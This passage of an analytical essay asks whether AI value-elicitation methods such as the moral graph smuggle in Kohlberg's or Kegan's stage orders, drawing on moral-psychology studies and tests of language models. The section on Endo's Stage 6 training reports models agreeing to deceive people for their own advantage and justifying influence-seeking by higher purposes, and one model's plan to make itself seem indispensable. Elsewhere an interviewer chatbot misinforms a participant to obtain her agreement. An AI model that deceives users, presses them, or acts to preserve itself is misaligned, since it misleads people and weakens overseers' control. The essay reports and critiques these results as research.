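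The pattern was similar in all eight regions, but the negative effect was not significant in three of them, including North America. The moral graph study used only Americans, so its participants may not have judged anyone less wise for being caring. The regional samples were also not representative, and the North American one consisted of students.

People can be reflective without being at a late stage. Someone at Stage 4 can think carefully, draw on experience and stay calm while she works out what the law requires. Kegan's self-authoring mind is more closely tied to reflection, since it involves examining what one used to take for granted, but a person without it can still think logically about how to please his boss. If participants in the moral graph study favour reflective people, many arrows may point to cards that look like later stages even though nobody is using a stage order.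 Favouring reflection would still be a hidden criterion, but a different one from stage order, and the objections to Kohlberg wouldn't automatically apply to it.

### Coding the published transitions

The moral graph paper describes a few transitions in enough detail for a reader to try to assign stages to them. It is easy to interpret each one as a move to a later stage, and almost as easy to interpret it as something else.

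In the move from discipline to curiosity, the discipline card mentions role models and strategies. A person who follows role models may have a socialized mind, while one who follows her own passions may have a self-authoring mind. In Kohlberg's terms, discipline could be keeping to society's standards (Stage 4) and curiosity could be individual freedom (Stage 5), although the later Kohlberg would probably say that neither is about justice. But the narrator also prefers curiosity because it is more enjoyable. Doing what one enjoys is typical of Stage 2, and Kegan's instrumental mind is subject to its own needs and interests. A child who gives up piano practice for a computer game that fascinates him makes much the same move.

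The move from religious adherence to faith-anchored personal growth seems to follow the stages even more clearly, although Klingefjord and colleagues say only that the growth card won in the same branch of the graph, not that a single arrow connects the two. The adherence card mentions loyalty to religious principles and the consequences of not following them. Rest and colleagues place morality based on the known will of God with the maintaining norms schema, which comes from Stage 4. The growth card is about a person's relationship with their faith and their own conscience, which suggests Stage 5 and a self-authoring mind.

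The interview behind the adherence card supports another reading. The participant said she had once thought she was pregnant while at college, and would have had an abortion because she was mainly concerned about herself. She had since matured in her faith, changed her mind about abortion and learned to think about how others would feel. By her own account, she had grown into adherence after examining her earlier self, so she may have held it with a self-authoring mind. Meanwhile, many churches teach their members to seek a personal relationship with God. Someone who values this because her congregation expects it, or because she doesn't want to let God down, could be at Stage 3 with a socialized mind.

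In the third transition, a person who is unsure what to choose goes from following her intuition to examining her confusion. This doesn't clearly fit Kohlberg's stages, because neither value is a reason for thinking an action right or wrong. It fits Kegan's theory well, since the person starts to look at a feeling that used to guide her. But an experienced nurse's intuition may come from years of her own judgment, and her confusion may come from worrying about what her colleagues will think. If she stops trusting herself in order to consider their opinions, she may be moving back from a self-authoring mind towards a socialized one.

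| Transition | Kohlberg's stages | Kegan's orders | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline to curiosity | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 2 (Kohlberg), 3 to 2 (Kegan) |
| Religious adherence to faith-anchored personal growth | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 3 (both) |
| Following intuition to examining confusion | No clear stage | 3 to 4 | 4 to 3 (Kegan) |

The first readings seem somewhat more natural than the rival ones, especially for religious adherence. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a fourth case that fits Kegan. Participants thought it better for ChatGPT to help people find mentors than to give them a list of viewpoints, and better still to help them think critically and apply their own critiques.

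Even so, these four examples don't prove anything about the graph as a whole. If arrows were equally likely to point to an earlier or a later stage, four drawn at random would all point to later stages one time in 16. The researchers didn't draw these at random, but picked them from about 100 arrows to explain their method, so they probably chose ones that readers would find convincing. If readers think that people grow out of obedience and into independence, arrows that fit this view make the best examples. Anyone who codes the examples also knows which value was judged wiser, and may be inclined to look for signs of maturity in it.

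### How to test all the arrows

A proper test would cover every arrow. The researchers have published the graph's data, so others could run this test without recruiting new voters. Coders trained in Kohlberg's or Kegan's theory would read the 85 cards in random order, without seeing the arrows or knowing what the test was for. At least two coders would independently assign each card a stage, or record that it fit none. Once they had finished, someone would count how many arrows led from a card at an earlier stage to one at a later stage.

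Coders would have to leave out many cards, because a card lists what a person pays attention to but not why, and both theories depend on how a person reasons. Even with 20 completed sentences from each person, the raters in the study by Xiao and colleagues often disagreed about people's orders. If coders couldn't agree about the cards, any effect of stage order on the votes would have to come from something vaguer than Kohlberg's or Kegan's actual stages.

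Suppose coders can place the two ends of each of 40 arrows at different stages. If stage makes no difference, each arrow is as likely to point to the earlier stage as to the later one, like a fair coin toss, so we would expect about 20 each way. A sign test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. That probability is about 3.8 percent for a split of 27 to 13 and about 8.1 percent for 26 to 14. By the usual 5 percent standard, 27 arrows pointing to the later stage would therefore count as evidence of a tendency, but 26 would not.

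This test could easily miss a weak tendency. If 60 percent of such arrows pointed to later stages, a sample of 40 would reach 27 only about one time in five. If 70 percent did, it would reach 27 about seven times in ten. A result of 23 out of 40 would therefore not rule out a stage order in the graph.

The test could also find a tendency too easily, because it treats each arrow as separate evidence even though arrows share cards. If ten arrows lead to curiosity and a coder places curiosity too high, that one mistake affects all ten. To allow for this, a researcher could keep the arrows as they are, shuffle the stages among the cards thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled stages produce a tendency at least as strong as the original one.

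Assuming that each arrow is equally likely to point to an earlier or a later stage has a further problem, because GPT-4 chose which transitions to put to participants. If it mostly proposed moves to later stages, most arrows would point that way even if participants paid no attention to stages. Researchers should therefore also code the rejected proposals and check whether participants accepted moves to later stages at a higher rate than moves to earlier ones.

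Even a clear result wouldn't show why participants voted as they did. They might favor later-stage values because those values are better in these contexts. For the abortion question, Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which participants said that they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22 percent of these conversations (about 13), and it rose towards the top of the graph as more votes came in. Coders would probably give it a late stage, but participants may have voted for it because they recognized something that women who had faced the decision had learned. The number of conversations is small, and the other women expressed 19 different values, so this isn't strong evidence of what experience teaches.

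To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need contexts in which the later-stage value is clearly the worse guide. For example, a parent teaching a four-year-old to cross a busy road could focus on getting the child to stop when told or on helping him form his own view about traffic. The second sounds more like self-authorship but is much more dangerous. If participants chose the first, they would be responding to the context. If many still thought that a parent who moved from the first to the second had become wiser, their votes would be hard to explain without something like a stage order.

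## Does a later stage bring better values or better conduct?

If the arrows in a moral graph tended to point toward later stages, that would be good news provided later stages are better. Mathematics students who compare two proofs usually prefer the valid one, and nobody objects that a hidden standard of validity guided their choice. Kohlberg argued that people at later stages can solve moral problems that people at earlier stages can't, and Kegan argued that later forms of mind correct more distortions. If they were right, participants who learned that they had been following a stage order would have no reason to take back their votes. Philosophical argument hasn't settled whether they were right, but there is also evidence about how people at different stages behave.

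### Stage scores and conduct

In 1984 Kohlberg and his colleague Daniel Candee proposed that people's stage shapes what they judge to be right, and that they act on this judgment if they feel responsible and have enough self-control. *Selfish Incentive, Moral Choice, and Moral Justification* (Carpendale, 1990) reports that Kohlberg and Candee reviewed studies in which people at each higher stage were more likely to choose the right action. The psychologist Augusto Blasi had also found in 1980 that most studies linked higher stages with better conduct.

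The Defining Issues Test gives similar results. Rest and colleagues cite a review that found a statistically significant link between scores and 32 of 47 measures of behaviour, including helpful acts and sound professional decisions. In 2015 Villegas and Vargas-Trujillo combined studies of many kinds of behaviour and found a correlation of .20 between moral reasoning and behaviour. The link is stronger for crime. Across 72 studies of people aged 11 to 20, offenders reasoned at lower levels than non-offenders (a correlation of −.34). If the two groups were the same size and their scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen non-offender would score higher than a randomly chosen offender about 69% of the time.

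Even a correlation of .20 could matter for AI, because a model that gave slightly better advice in each of several million conversations would do a lot of good.

But a correlation of .20 means that differences in moral reasoning account for only about 4 percent of the differences in behaviour. Moral identity, or how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of self, predicts moral behaviour about equally well (.22 across 111 studies). Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies covering 4,376 people and found only a weak link between psychopathy and abnormal moral reasoning (.10). Many callous and manipulative people can apparently reason about right and wrong nearly as well as anyone else.

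Moral reasoning may not cause the differences in behaviour that go with it. Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, found that people with greater academic ability score higher on the Defining Issues Test (.24 across 18 studies). Ability and schooling could help people both score well and stay out of trouble. Colby and Kohlberg themselves thought the atmosphere of a traditional prison lowers moral reasoning, so custody may also reduce some young offenders' scores.

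Kohlberg and Candee's evidence is also partly circular, because they counted an action as right if people at Stage 5 agreed on it. People at Stage 4 chose these actions more often than people at Stage 3, which is informative. But someone who doubts that Stage 5 is better can also doubt that the actions were right.

### When honesty costs money

People can say what Heinz should do without giving anything up themselves. Carpendale wanted to know how people reason when morality conflicts with their own interests, so he asked 40 male university students how much they would tell a buyer about the defects in a used article. The price they could charge ranged from $2 if they disclosed everything to $20 if they disclosed nothing. A higher price left less money for the buyer, who was supposedly another participant. Half the students kept the money they made, and the other half made the choice hypothetically.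 All of them then answered two of Kohlberg's dilemmas, one about Heinz and one about the judge who has to decide whether to sentence him.

The students averaged 342 on Kohlberg's dilemmas, between Stages 3 and 4, but 241 on the sale, between Stages 2 and 3. Every student scored lower on the sale, 29 of them by at least a full stage. This was partly because Carpendale asked for reasons on both sides, and nearly all the reasons for hiding the defects were at Stage 2, for example that the seller was just trying to survive. But even the reasons for disclosing the defects averaged 279.

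The real money doesn't seem to have caused the drop to a lower stage of reasoning. The students who kept the money were more honest, charging $8.50 on average, compared with $11.95 in the hypothetical group. Carpendale suggests that real money made them think more about the buyer who would lose it. Both groups still charged more on average than the $4.55 that students on average thought was right.

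Other studies have mixed results. Carpendale counts eight that used Kohlberg's final scoring system to compare reasoning on his dilemmas with reasoning on others. Five found lower-stage reasoning on the other dilemmas, including a study of striking physicians in Israel. Three found about the same level, including a study of Israeli soldiers' disobedience during the Lebanon war. Both groups had faced real choices, so real consequences don't always lower people's reasoning. People can also use good principles selfishly. When William Damon had children divide real candy bars, the older ones appealed to either equal shares or merit, depending on which gave them more.

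The students' scores on Kohlberg's dilemmas barely correlated (.08) with how much they disclosed to the buyer. No student scored as low as Stage 2 or as high as Stage 5, so a larger and more varied sample might show a link.

Participants in the moral graph trial also had nothing at stake when they read stories about other people, so their votes may show what they admire rather than how they would behave. This may not be a problem for finding wise values, since people can recognize good conduct that they don't live up to.

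### The stages of moral exemplars

Researchers can also start with people who have behaved unusually well and study how they reason. For *Some Do Care* (1992), Anne Colby and William Damon asked scholars and religious leaders what makes someone a moral exemplar and whom they would nominate. They then interviewed 23 Americans who had spent years on causes such as civil rights and the relief of poverty, often making personal sacrifices. About half scored at the conventional level on Kohlberg's dilemmas, some as low as Stage 3. The rest scored at Stage 5 or between Stages 4 and 5.

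So people can devote their lives to others without reasoning at a late stage. But half is far more than the share of ordinary adults who reason postconventionally, so the study doesn't show that stage is irrelevant. To tell whether it mattered, Colby and Damon would have needed a comparison group of similar age and education. The exemplars were all very sure of what they ought to do and saw little conflict between that and what they wanted for themselves. These traits seem closer to moral identity than to skill at resolving dilemmas.

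The exemplars also make it harder to defend using a stage order to choose values. A developer who took values only from people at the latest stages would exclude about half of these exemplars.

### Better values, or more liberal ones?

Emler, who thinks that the upper stages differ mainly in politics, tested this in 1983 with Renwick and Malone. They gave the Defining Issues Test to students who described themselves as left-wing, moderate or right-wing, and the left-wing students had higher P-scores. The students then took the test again, answering as they thought either an extreme conservative or an extreme radical would. Right-wing and moderate students raised their scores when they answered as a radical. Emler and his colleagues concluded that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing".

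If a conservative student's score is low because he hasn't yet developed postconventional thinking, he shouldn't be able to raise it just by answering as a radical would. The result suggests he could recognize the postconventional statements all along but thought others mattered more. A defender of the test could reply that he only knew what radicals sound like, without understanding their reasoning. That is possible, but then some people with high scores may also have chosen statements without understanding them.

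In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* (1989), Markoulis tested the idea again in a different political culture. He asked 75 politically active students and graduates to answer from their own perspective and from a contrasting one, and interpreted the results as support for Emler. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), a paper on research into accountants' ethics, describes another experiment that suggests the test is politically biased.

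Rest and colleagues argue that politics and moral judgment are related but distinct, like height and weight. In their view, both the left and the right have simple and sophisticated versions of their ideas. They point out that scores rise with age and education, which would be puzzling if the test measured only politics, because conservatives don't simply turn into liberals as they grow up. They also report that scores still predict other things, such as behaviour, when researchers control for political attitudes.

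This is a good answer to the claim that moral reasoning is nothing but politics. By 1999 Emler himself no longer thought that the test's Stage 5 statements reflect political attitudes, though he still thought that the Stage 4 statements do. But a measure can be partly political, and education may make people more liberal as well as better at reasoning.

Estimates of the correlation between political attitudes and scores differ greatly. Rest and colleagues report correlations of .40 to .65, while Corcoran and colleagues combined 14 later studies with 12,814 participants and found an average of only −.07. The individual results varied widely, so an average near zero could hide stronger correlations in opposite directions. If the true correlation is as weak as that average, Emler's original claim must be wrong, but that wouldn't explain why his students could raise their scores by pretending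 to be radicals.

The political question matters for value elicitation because the test's scores are related to people's opinions on issues such as abortion. Rest and colleagues report that scores and measures of cultural ideology together account for up to two-thirds of the variation in such opinions. The moral graph trial included a question about abortion. If participants preferred later-stage values on that question, they might have been recognizing better moral thinking or taking one side of a political dispute without noticing.

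### Why late-stage leaders can do more harm

Later stages might also make people more capable of doing harm. Lichtenstein, Smith and Torbert (1995) make this argument about managers in *Leadership and ethical development*, although they believe in stages. They use Torbert's sequence of management styles, which parallels Kohlberg's and Kegan's stages. A "Technician" trusts one correct method, an "Achiever" works towards the organization's goals, and a "Strategist" knows that people see the world through different frameworks and that those frameworks can change. In six studies of almost 500 managers, only about 10 percent were Strategists.

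Lichtenstein and colleagues think a Strategist can make better ethical judgments because she considers more sides of a problem. But she can also manipulate people by using her understanding of their frameworks. Leaders at later stages tend to take larger risks, in larger systems and over longer periods, so their failures hurt more people. Their subordinates may also be unable to follow their reasoning, which makes it harder for anyone to correct them.

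One of their examples is Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, whom they count as a Strategist. They admire his feel for negotiation but think his attachment to his own theory of foreign policy made him arrogant. They say he gave the National Security Council power beyond the State Department's control, and that this later became the basis for the Iran-Contra affair. Their other example is William Norris, the founder of the computer company Control Data. He invested in inner cities and poor countries on the theory that meeting social needs would create new markets, and pushed this so far that he nearly ruined the company.

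These cases illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it, because Lichtenstein and colleagues chose them and didn't compare the harm done by large numbers of leaders at different stages. They also describe Harold Geneen, who headed the conglomerate ITT, as an Achiever, one step below Strategist. Under Geneen, ITT funded opposition to Salvador Allende in Chile. A leader evidently doesn't need to be at a late stage to do harm on that scale, and power may explain the damage better than stage.

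Still, Lichtenstein and colleagues are right that greater understanding can serve bad ends as well as good ones. They also admit that people at different stages disagree about what counts as good. They suggest that judgments from later stages may be better because they take more into account, and that only people who reach those stages can see this. They call this reply elitist in tone but possibly true. People at earlier stages would have no way to check it, which is a serious drawback if the order of stages is supposed to guide an AI system that people at every stage will use.

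### Training models to reason at Stage 6

Endo (2026) explicitly uses an order of moral stages in *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*. He argues that feedback from people at later stages is better and that averaging everyone's preferences dilutes it. Klingefjord and colleagues also object to averaging, but they let participants decide which values are wiser, whereas Endo chose Kohlberg's Stage 6 as the target in advance.

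Endo gives three reasons for this choice. Principles such as justice and human dignity apply in new situations that a list of rules doesn't cover. He also thinks they appear in many cultures, which makes them a more universal target than local norms. And a model that has internalized them should be harder to corrupt through loopholes in its rules or appeals to self-interest.

For Endo's study, the language model GPT-4o wrote 50 moral dilemmas in Japanese, and an expert in human development checked them. A model answered each dilemma in its usual way, and the answer was then rewritten to follow Kohlberg's Stage 6. Endo trained models from three families on the rewritten answers, then trained them to prefer these to the models' original answers. Two reviewers who knew Kohlberg's scoring method rated the models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. Endo also gave the models 40 test prompts that invited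 them to deceive people for the models' own advantage, and two reviewers judged whether each model went along.

| Model | Average stage before | Average stage after | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Japanese) | 4.7 | 6.0 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o (English) | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.5% |
| Llama 3, larger | 5.1 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Llama 3, smaller | 5.0 | 5.8 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, larger | 4.8 | 5.7 | 37.5% |
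| Qwen3, smaller | 4.5 | 5.8 | 50.0% |

The stage scores rose in every model, but not every model became less deceptive. GPT-4o's rate of deceptive answers fell from 62.5 to 12.5 percent in Japanese and from 45 to 22.5 percent in English. The rates for the Llama 3 models stayed very high. The larger Qwen3 model's rate rose from 22.5 to 37.5 percent and the smaller one's from 40 to 50 percent. With 40 prompts, these increases could easily be chance, and Endo reports a p-value of .22 for the larger model. By the same test, GPT-4o's improvement in English has a p-value of about .06, so only its improvement in Japanese is clear.

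Endo thinks the difference arose mainly from how deeply the training changed each model. He trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, which he infers adjusts most of the model. For Llama 3 and Qwen3, he used a method that trains only a small set of added weights. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways, and GPT-4o had itself written the Stage 6 answers it was trained on. Endo says he would need to train all the models by the same method to find out. All three model families are several generations old, so newer models may respond differently.

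The stage scores are hard to interpret. Before this training, the models already averaged about Stage 5, which few adults reach. The reviewers agreed closely about the stages, even though Kohlberg had given up scoring Stage 6. The reviewers may have been recognizing words such as "dignity" and "universal", which a model can learn to use from 50 examples.

The judgments about deception are also uncertain, because Endo didn't measure how often the two reviewers agreed. He says that the trained Qwen3 models often justified deceptive strategies by appealing to a higher ethical purpose. His example is a plan for gaining influence that includes promoting the ethical use of AI. But *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth* (Endo, 2025) presents a rather similar answer from GPT-4o as a success. The trained model proposed to share knowledge and cooperate with people, but also to make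 its existence seem "natural and indispensable" to them. This is a more polite form of self-protection, and it is not obvious that a model with better values would want it.

The experiment gives only limited support to Endo's case for Stage 6. The models did apply the principles to new dilemmas, at least in words. But he didn't test whether people in different cultures would accept the answers, and the results support his claim that Stage 6 protects a model against corruption only for GPT-4o. Even that result may not be due to Stage 6, because Endo didn't train a comparison model on 50 careful answers from another stage. A model that refused to deceive people because the rules forbid it would be reasoning at Stage 4, and it would have passed the same test. A developer who looked only at stage scores would have judged the larger Qwen3 model much improved, though there was no sign that it had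 become more honest.

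## Do the gender and cultural objections apply to AI value elicitation?

Gilligan and the cultural critics objected to Kohlberg's choice of subjects and to how his scorers read their answers. The moral graph has no stages or scorers, so these objections don't automatically apply to it. But someone still has to choose the participants, turn their answers into values cards, write the stories and combine the votes. A preference for rights over care, or for conscience over tradition, could enter at any of these steps. In Endo's experiment, every objection to Stage 6 applies directly.

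### Who takes part

The gender objection fails as a complaint about sampling. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the sample matched the US population by sex. Jaffee and Hyde found only a small difference between women's and men's use of care reasoning, so a sample like this will include plenty of people of both sexes who reason mainly from care.

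The cultural objection applies in full. The sample was American, and so were the questions, one of which was about the January 6 rioters and another about a Christian girl. None was about what a widow should eat or whether a man owes his nephew an education, so nobody wrote a card about either. Klingefjord and colleagues say they sampled only Americans because of cost. The Meaning Alignment Institute still hopes for one model that people around the world can consider wise, and it planned to gather values from other countries later.

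Kumar and Jurgens's *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) gives some idea of what an American sample might miss. They asked speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish to choose between two actions in a series of dilemmas, then rate how much factors such as emotion, law and relationships had influenced their choices. All six groups rated moral considerations the most influential. But Hindi and Arabic speakers rated sacred values higher than the other groups did, and Chinese speakers rated politeness higher.

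These differences may understate the real ones. The detailed part of the study had only about 80 people per language, recruited through the same website as the American trial, and people who take paid surveys online may be more alike across cultures than their neighbours are. A language model wrote most of the dilemmas, based on classic ones that included Kohlberg's, and the rest came from Reddit, so a dilemma that only makes sense in a Hindu temple town was unlikely to appear.

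The obvious safeguard is to recruit people in other countries and let them choose the questions too, but someone would then have to decide how much each country counts. Neuman (2026) raises this problem in *Justice After Identity* about the text used to train models. Developers could weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and he thinks none of these choices is neutral. Anyone building a worldwide moral graph would face the same choice. Allocating votes by population would give India and China about a third of them, while giving every country the same number would make Iceland count for as much as India.

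### How the interviewer turns answers into values

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full. They picked it because GPT-4 had rated the participant's first answer the most ideological response to the abortion question. The participant, a Christian woman, wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl in the question not to have an abortion. She wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that abortion would be murder.

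The chatbot asked her about a time her faith had guided a difficult decision. She recalled the pregnancy scare at college, when she would have had an abortion. Now she thinks about how others would feel, and when she is unsure she looks to the Bible.

The chatbot turned this into the "Religious Adherence" card, which says that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists loyalty, the consequences of not following those beliefs, situations where the beliefs guide the user's decisions, and actions that fit the beliefs.

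She said the card was exactly right, as long as the user was a Christian. She believed that other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. It asked whether she was now satisfied, and she said no. It then told her that the purpose was to learn how her values might guide ChatGPT's conversations with her, and asked again. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she answered. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the published card doesn't include that condition.

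She gave her final, qualified yes after the chatbot misinformed her about what her card was for. The project was supposed to produce one model for everybody, and her card became part of the shared graph.

The card is also close to the opposite of her view. She thought people should follow God's law because it is true. Under the card, ChatGPT should support people in whatever they believe, a principle of toleration that she had twice rejected. Rest and his colleagues would count that principle, but not hers, as postconventional because people of any faith can share it. Nobody told the chatbot to apply their definition, but the result was much the same as if someone had. Kohlberg's scorers had a similar problem with the kibbutz members. At this step, the cultural objection applies almost unchanged.

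The gender objection applies to the same card. The woman had said she learned to think about other people's feelings, and the chatbot repeated this back to her, but the card mentions neither this nor the baby's pain. Anyone who read only the card would think she cared about nothing but obedience. Gilligan made a very similar complaint, that scorers overlooked care when it came in an unfamiliar form.

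The chatbot can reasonably be defended, because people of every faith use ChatGPT and it can't serve them all if it assumes that all but one of their religions are false. Many Christians wouldn't want it to assume that. But in that case the developers are applying a rule of their own, and they should say so instead of recording a tolerant value under the name of someone who doesn't hold it. They might not have needed the rule, since "when the user is a Christian" would have been a natural context for her card. But GPT-4 writes the contexts from the user's question, so the process has no place for a condition that a participant adds.

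The chatbot did this by design. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, it looks behind a rule or slogan for "a relatable, more universal value", and religious rules often exist to protect such values. The institute's example is a participant who says the girl should talk to her local religious leader, perhaps because she needs wise mentors. Many participants may well mean that. For a Catholic, though, a 28-year-old priest can hear the girl's confession and a grandmother who knows far more about life can't, yet a card about wise mentors would suit the grandmother better. The institute treats the other side's slogans the same way, suggesting that "Her body, her choice" may really be about people having to live with their decisions. So the method is fairly even-handed between the American parties, but less so between people who think a rule needs a further purpose and people who think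 God's command is enough.

Klingefjord and colleagues also cite as evidence for the method that winning values tend to be less ideological than people's initial answers. But their rating prompt includes "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as one sign of ideology, so someone who believes that a moral law binds everyone will seem more ideological than someone who would leave each person to their conscience. The value that beat "Religious Adherence" in its part of the graph was about personal conscience, so part of the improvement comes from how the prompt defines ideology.

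One interview, chosen because it was extreme, can't show how often this happens. Most participants felt well represented, and those who began with more ideological answers were no less likely to say that their values expressed what they cared about. When the system replaced a new card with a similar one someone else had already written, 95 percent said that the older card represented them well. This is good evidence against widespread misreading, but it is weakened by the published interview, which shows how the chatbot could get a participant to agree by asking three times.

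Participants can already ask for changes to their cards, but that safeguard failed here. A stronger one would be to show voters, on the card itself, any condition the participant still insists on. Researchers could also have people from the participant's own tradition compare the interviews with the cards, much as Edwards wanted anthropologists to help correct Kohlberg's manual. These reviewers would list the considerations in each interview and note which ones appear on the card. If considerations about care or religious duty were left out more often than considerations about rights, the interviewer would be biased, even if every participant had clicked "yes".

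### "Informed Autonomy" and Gilligan's abortion interviews

In Gilligan's interviews, women considering abortion talked about selfishness, responsibility, and who would be hurt. In the trial, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in the 60 conversations with participants who had had or considered an abortion, which gives a different impression.

A supporter of Gilligan could say that the method recast women's experience in the language of individual rights and lost part of it between the interview and the card. The name "Informed Autonomy" would fit Kohlberg's Stage 5 better than most of what Gilligan heard. She was listening for how women thought about their relationships, whereas the chatbot's task was to produce a short list of things to pay attention to. The Christian woman's concern for other people was in her interview but not on her card, and the same may have happened to others.

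A supporter of the moral graph could answer that this time the women chose the words. They approved their cards, and other participants then judged the value wiser than its rivals. By contrast, nobody asked the women whom Kohlberg's scorers marked down which answers they thought were wiser. Gilligan's theory also has a place for autonomy, since a woman at its third level considers her own needs as well as those of others. And American women may talk about abortion differently now than in the 1970s.

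I think the supporter of the graph has the better case, but mainly because the two studies asked different questions. Gilligan asked women how they were making up their minds, while the trial asked what ChatGPT should consider when a stranger wants advice. A woman could decide by thinking about her partner, her parents and the child she might have, and still want a chatbot to give her the facts and leave the decision to her. "Informed Autonomy" is a sensible value for an adviser, whatever the person being advised is like. We can learn little from it about whether women reason from care, so it can't confirm or refute Gilligan's view.

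Klingefjord and colleagues use the result differently, as evidence that their method finds expertise without anyone choosing the experts. "Informed Autonomy" rose as votes came in when they ranked values by PageRank, but fell slightly when they ranked them by direct votes alone. That is encouraging, but it is one value and one question. They also don't say how often the other participants voiced this value. If men with no experience of the decision voiced it just as often, experience had little to do with it.

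The woman behind "Religious Adherence" may well be among the 60 experienced participants. GPT-4 identified them by checking whether they had mentioned having or considering an abortion, and she had said she would have had one. If she is among them, the same kind of experience produced both the winning value and one of the losing ones.

Researchers could settle part of this by using Nona Lyons's method of counting considerations of care and justice, first in those 60 conversations and then in the cards. If care were common in the conversations but rare in the cards, Gilligan's supporter would be right about the interviewer.

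### How language models talk about morality

GPT-4 also wrote the stories that participants voted on. Nobody seems to have measured the moral outlook of those stories, so the evidence has to come from how language models write about morality elsewhere.

An early study, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 itself on five dilemmas from the Defining Issues Test and four newer ones, in six languages. GPT-4's P-score was 55.7 in English, which the paper compares to the scores of graduate students. It was nearly as high in Spanish and Russian, but 49.4 in Chinese, 47.4 in Swahili and 42.4 in Hindi. On the Heinz dilemma alone, it fell from 64 in English to 27 in Hindi.

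GPT-4's answers in Hindi probably differed because it had learned from much less Hindi text and handled the language less well, not because it had a separate Hindi morality. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest this as one of the explanations. Whatever the cause, researchers who ran the trial in India with the same model would in effect have had a different interviewer. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may vary less.

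More recent models give answers that sound like those of people at the top of Kohlberg's scale. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) put six dilemmas to 13 models and used other language models to assign a stage to each of more than 600 answers.

| Kohlberg's stage | Models' answers | Typical adults (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
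| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86 percent of the models' answers. Even the smallest model averaged above Stage 5. It made no significant difference whether Kasat and colleagues asked the models directly, told them to reason step by step or told them to answer as a moral philosopher. The exact percentages may be as unreliable as Endo's stage scores, but the gap between the models and ordinary adults is too large for scoring errors alone to explain.

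Some of the models produced Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed to belong to Stage 3 or 4. Kohlberg would have objected to this comparison, since he thought people could reach the same choice from any of the lower stages. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to reproduce the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Whether they are right hardly matters for the moral graph, because a transition story only has to sound wise to its reader, and a model that has learned the rhetoric can write one that does.

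Models' self-descriptions follow the same pattern. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) prompted eight models to estimate how much of their own reasoning belonged to each stage, and the models put most of it at Stages 5 and 6. They also had the models rank five kinds of moral concern. All eight put care and fairness in the top two places, loyalty and authority in the middle, and purity last. Neuman and colleagues point out that a model's stated ranking may not match its behavior.

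Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, has better evidence because he compared models with people on particular cases. He had 21 models rate how wrong 116 acts were, on a scale used in an earlier survey of a representative sample of Americans. The models ranked the types of act in roughly the same order as people did, but they were harsher about harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity. The gap was largest for loyalty. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models differed more from the public than the smaller ones did. The models are all more than a year old, so this trend may not have continued.

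If GPT-4's stories had the same slant, the cultural objection would apply to them, and some Americans would have as much reason to complain as people abroad. Such a model would easily produce a story about someone who stops obeying and starts listening to their conscience, but its story about someone who learns to accept their elders' judgment instead of trusting their own might be stiff or hint at defeat.

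It is harder to say whether the gender objection applies. Models rate harm as more serious than people do, so they don't seem to undervalue care. But "care" in Kirgis's study means concern about suffering, as when a boy laughs at an amputee he passes on the subway, while Gilligan's care orientation starts from responsibility for particular people. The survey puts a girl who takes the car against her father's orders under authority, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year under loyalty. Models were lenient about both kinds of act. A model with these leanings might write stories that show great concern for strangers but miss why a daughter would give up a career to look after her mother.

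Newer models also write text that sounds more developed on Kegan's scale. Xiao and colleagues had 29 models complete the same 20 sentences as their human participants. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote like someone at Kegan's second order, while most of the leading recent models scored at the fourth order or between the fourth and fifth. One of the models did all the rating, so it may have favoured text like its own.

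Xiao and colleagues suggest that models which write this way may also read other people's words this way and rate them too high. Their results on the 83 human participants don't support this. A model gave the participants an average of 3.44, slightly lower than the 3.62 from human raters, and the difference is less than the half-order steps used in the ratings. However, when the researchers tried to rate people from ordinary chats with a language model, the ratings came out much too high and hardly agreed with those from the questionnaire. The trial's interviews were also free conversations, so it isn't safe to assume that an interviewer's errors will be small.

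Neuman argues that a model isn't necessarily neutral just because its answers constantly mention rights, inclusion and equality. That language may come from the kinds of text that dominate the model's training or from the people who rated its answers, and it may reflect one historical morality, perhaps that of modern universities and technology companies. The values may still be good, since the values of abolitionists also belonged to a particular time and place. But a company that has its model write the stories can't assume that the model is neutral.

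### Telling each story in both directions

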